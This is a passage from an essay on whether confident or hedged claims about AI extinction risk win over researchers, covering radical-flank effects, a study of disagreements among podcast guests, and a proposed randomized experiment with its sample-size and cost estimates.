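Any such effect also may not carry over to scientists. The participants reported how much they supported a group, which depends partly on whom they identify with. A researcher deciding whether AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction is judging a factual claim, and somebody else saying 98% shouldn't make it more plausible. Researchers also meet the people involved, review their papers and compete with them for money. Someone who reads about two animal rights groups can easily treat them as separate, but a professor who knows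 that the moderate and the radical in AI safety share a funder may find that harder.

The argument that unhedged claims give other researchers permission to speak is stronger, because people did speak up in September 2026 after Coxon resigned. But Coxon's posts, Hubinger's reply and the 2023 statement were all hedged. These cases suggest that researchers find it easier to speak up after a respected colleague does, but they don't show that the colleague has to sound certain. A more confident speaker might help less, because a researcher who puts the risk at 10% can repeat Hubinger's words but not Soares's.

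### Whether wording is the main obstacle

Both sides may be overestimating how much wording matters. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to identify the premises behind 209 conclusions about existential risk that guests reached on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

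If that is also true of ordinary researchers, neither a hedged claim nor an unhedged one will persuade someone who thinks engineers will always have time to fix their mistakes. That person would need evidence about whether mistakes will be recoverable, which is close to what Gates's interviewees meant when they asked for examples from current systems.

But people don't always state their real reasons. A researcher who is annoyed by Yudkowsky's certainty will seldom say so on a podcast, and will give a technical objection instead. Koçak and colleagues claim only to have analysed what people said. The guests were also prominent people with settled opinions, whereas safety advocates would presumably gain or lose the most allies among researchers who haven't thought much about the subject.

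### An experiment that could settle it

The obvious test is to give researchers the same argument at different levels of confidence. One randomly chosen group would read that AI may cause human extinction, with a probability of 10%. A second would read that extinction is the expected result. The evidence, length and requests would be identical, and neither version would name an author, so nobody could react to Soares's reputation. A third group would read about something unrelated. None of the texts would condemn anyone, so that the experiment wouldn't again confuse reactions to a frightening probability with reactions to an insult.

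The experimenters would then invite everyone to publicly sign a hedged statement and to join a project run by a moderate group that only wants better testing. A year later, they would check who had joined and what each person had published.

If the second group signed and joined less often than the first, that would be direct evidence of repulsion. Comparing the second group with the third, which read nothing about extinction, would show how unhedged claims affect moderates. If more people in the second group volunteered for the moderates, that would suggest a radical flank effect, and if fewer did, it would suggest taint, as long as the text made clear that the moderates hadn't written it. To test for permission, the experimenters could also ask participants for an anonymous estimate of the probability of extinction. If the unhedged text led more people to sign but left their anonymous estimates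 the same, it would have changed what they were willing to say publicly.

The answers would matter most for researchers who were already somewhat worried. The experimenters should therefore ask participants about extinction several weeks beforehand, among many other questions, so that they don't guess the study's purpose. The results should also include everyone assigned to a text, even those who stopped reading, because stopping may be the clearest sign that the text put them off.

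Real collaboration is rare, so the experiment would have to be big. Suppose 6% of the people who read the hedged version join the project within a year, against 4% of those who read the unhedged one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.02² ≈ 1,860

people. That makes nearly 5,600 for the three groups, more than the UCL survey managed. At the $50 that AI Impacts paid each respondent, the payments alone would come to about $280,000. Gates doubted in 2022 that there would be enough money or access to researchers even to repeat the reading test with the authors' names swapped. A cheaper first step would measure only signatures, which are much more common than collaborations.

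Even the full version would miss some of the possible damage, because a single text can't reproduce the effect of years of headlines, and people can't lose trust over a failed forecast until its date has passed.
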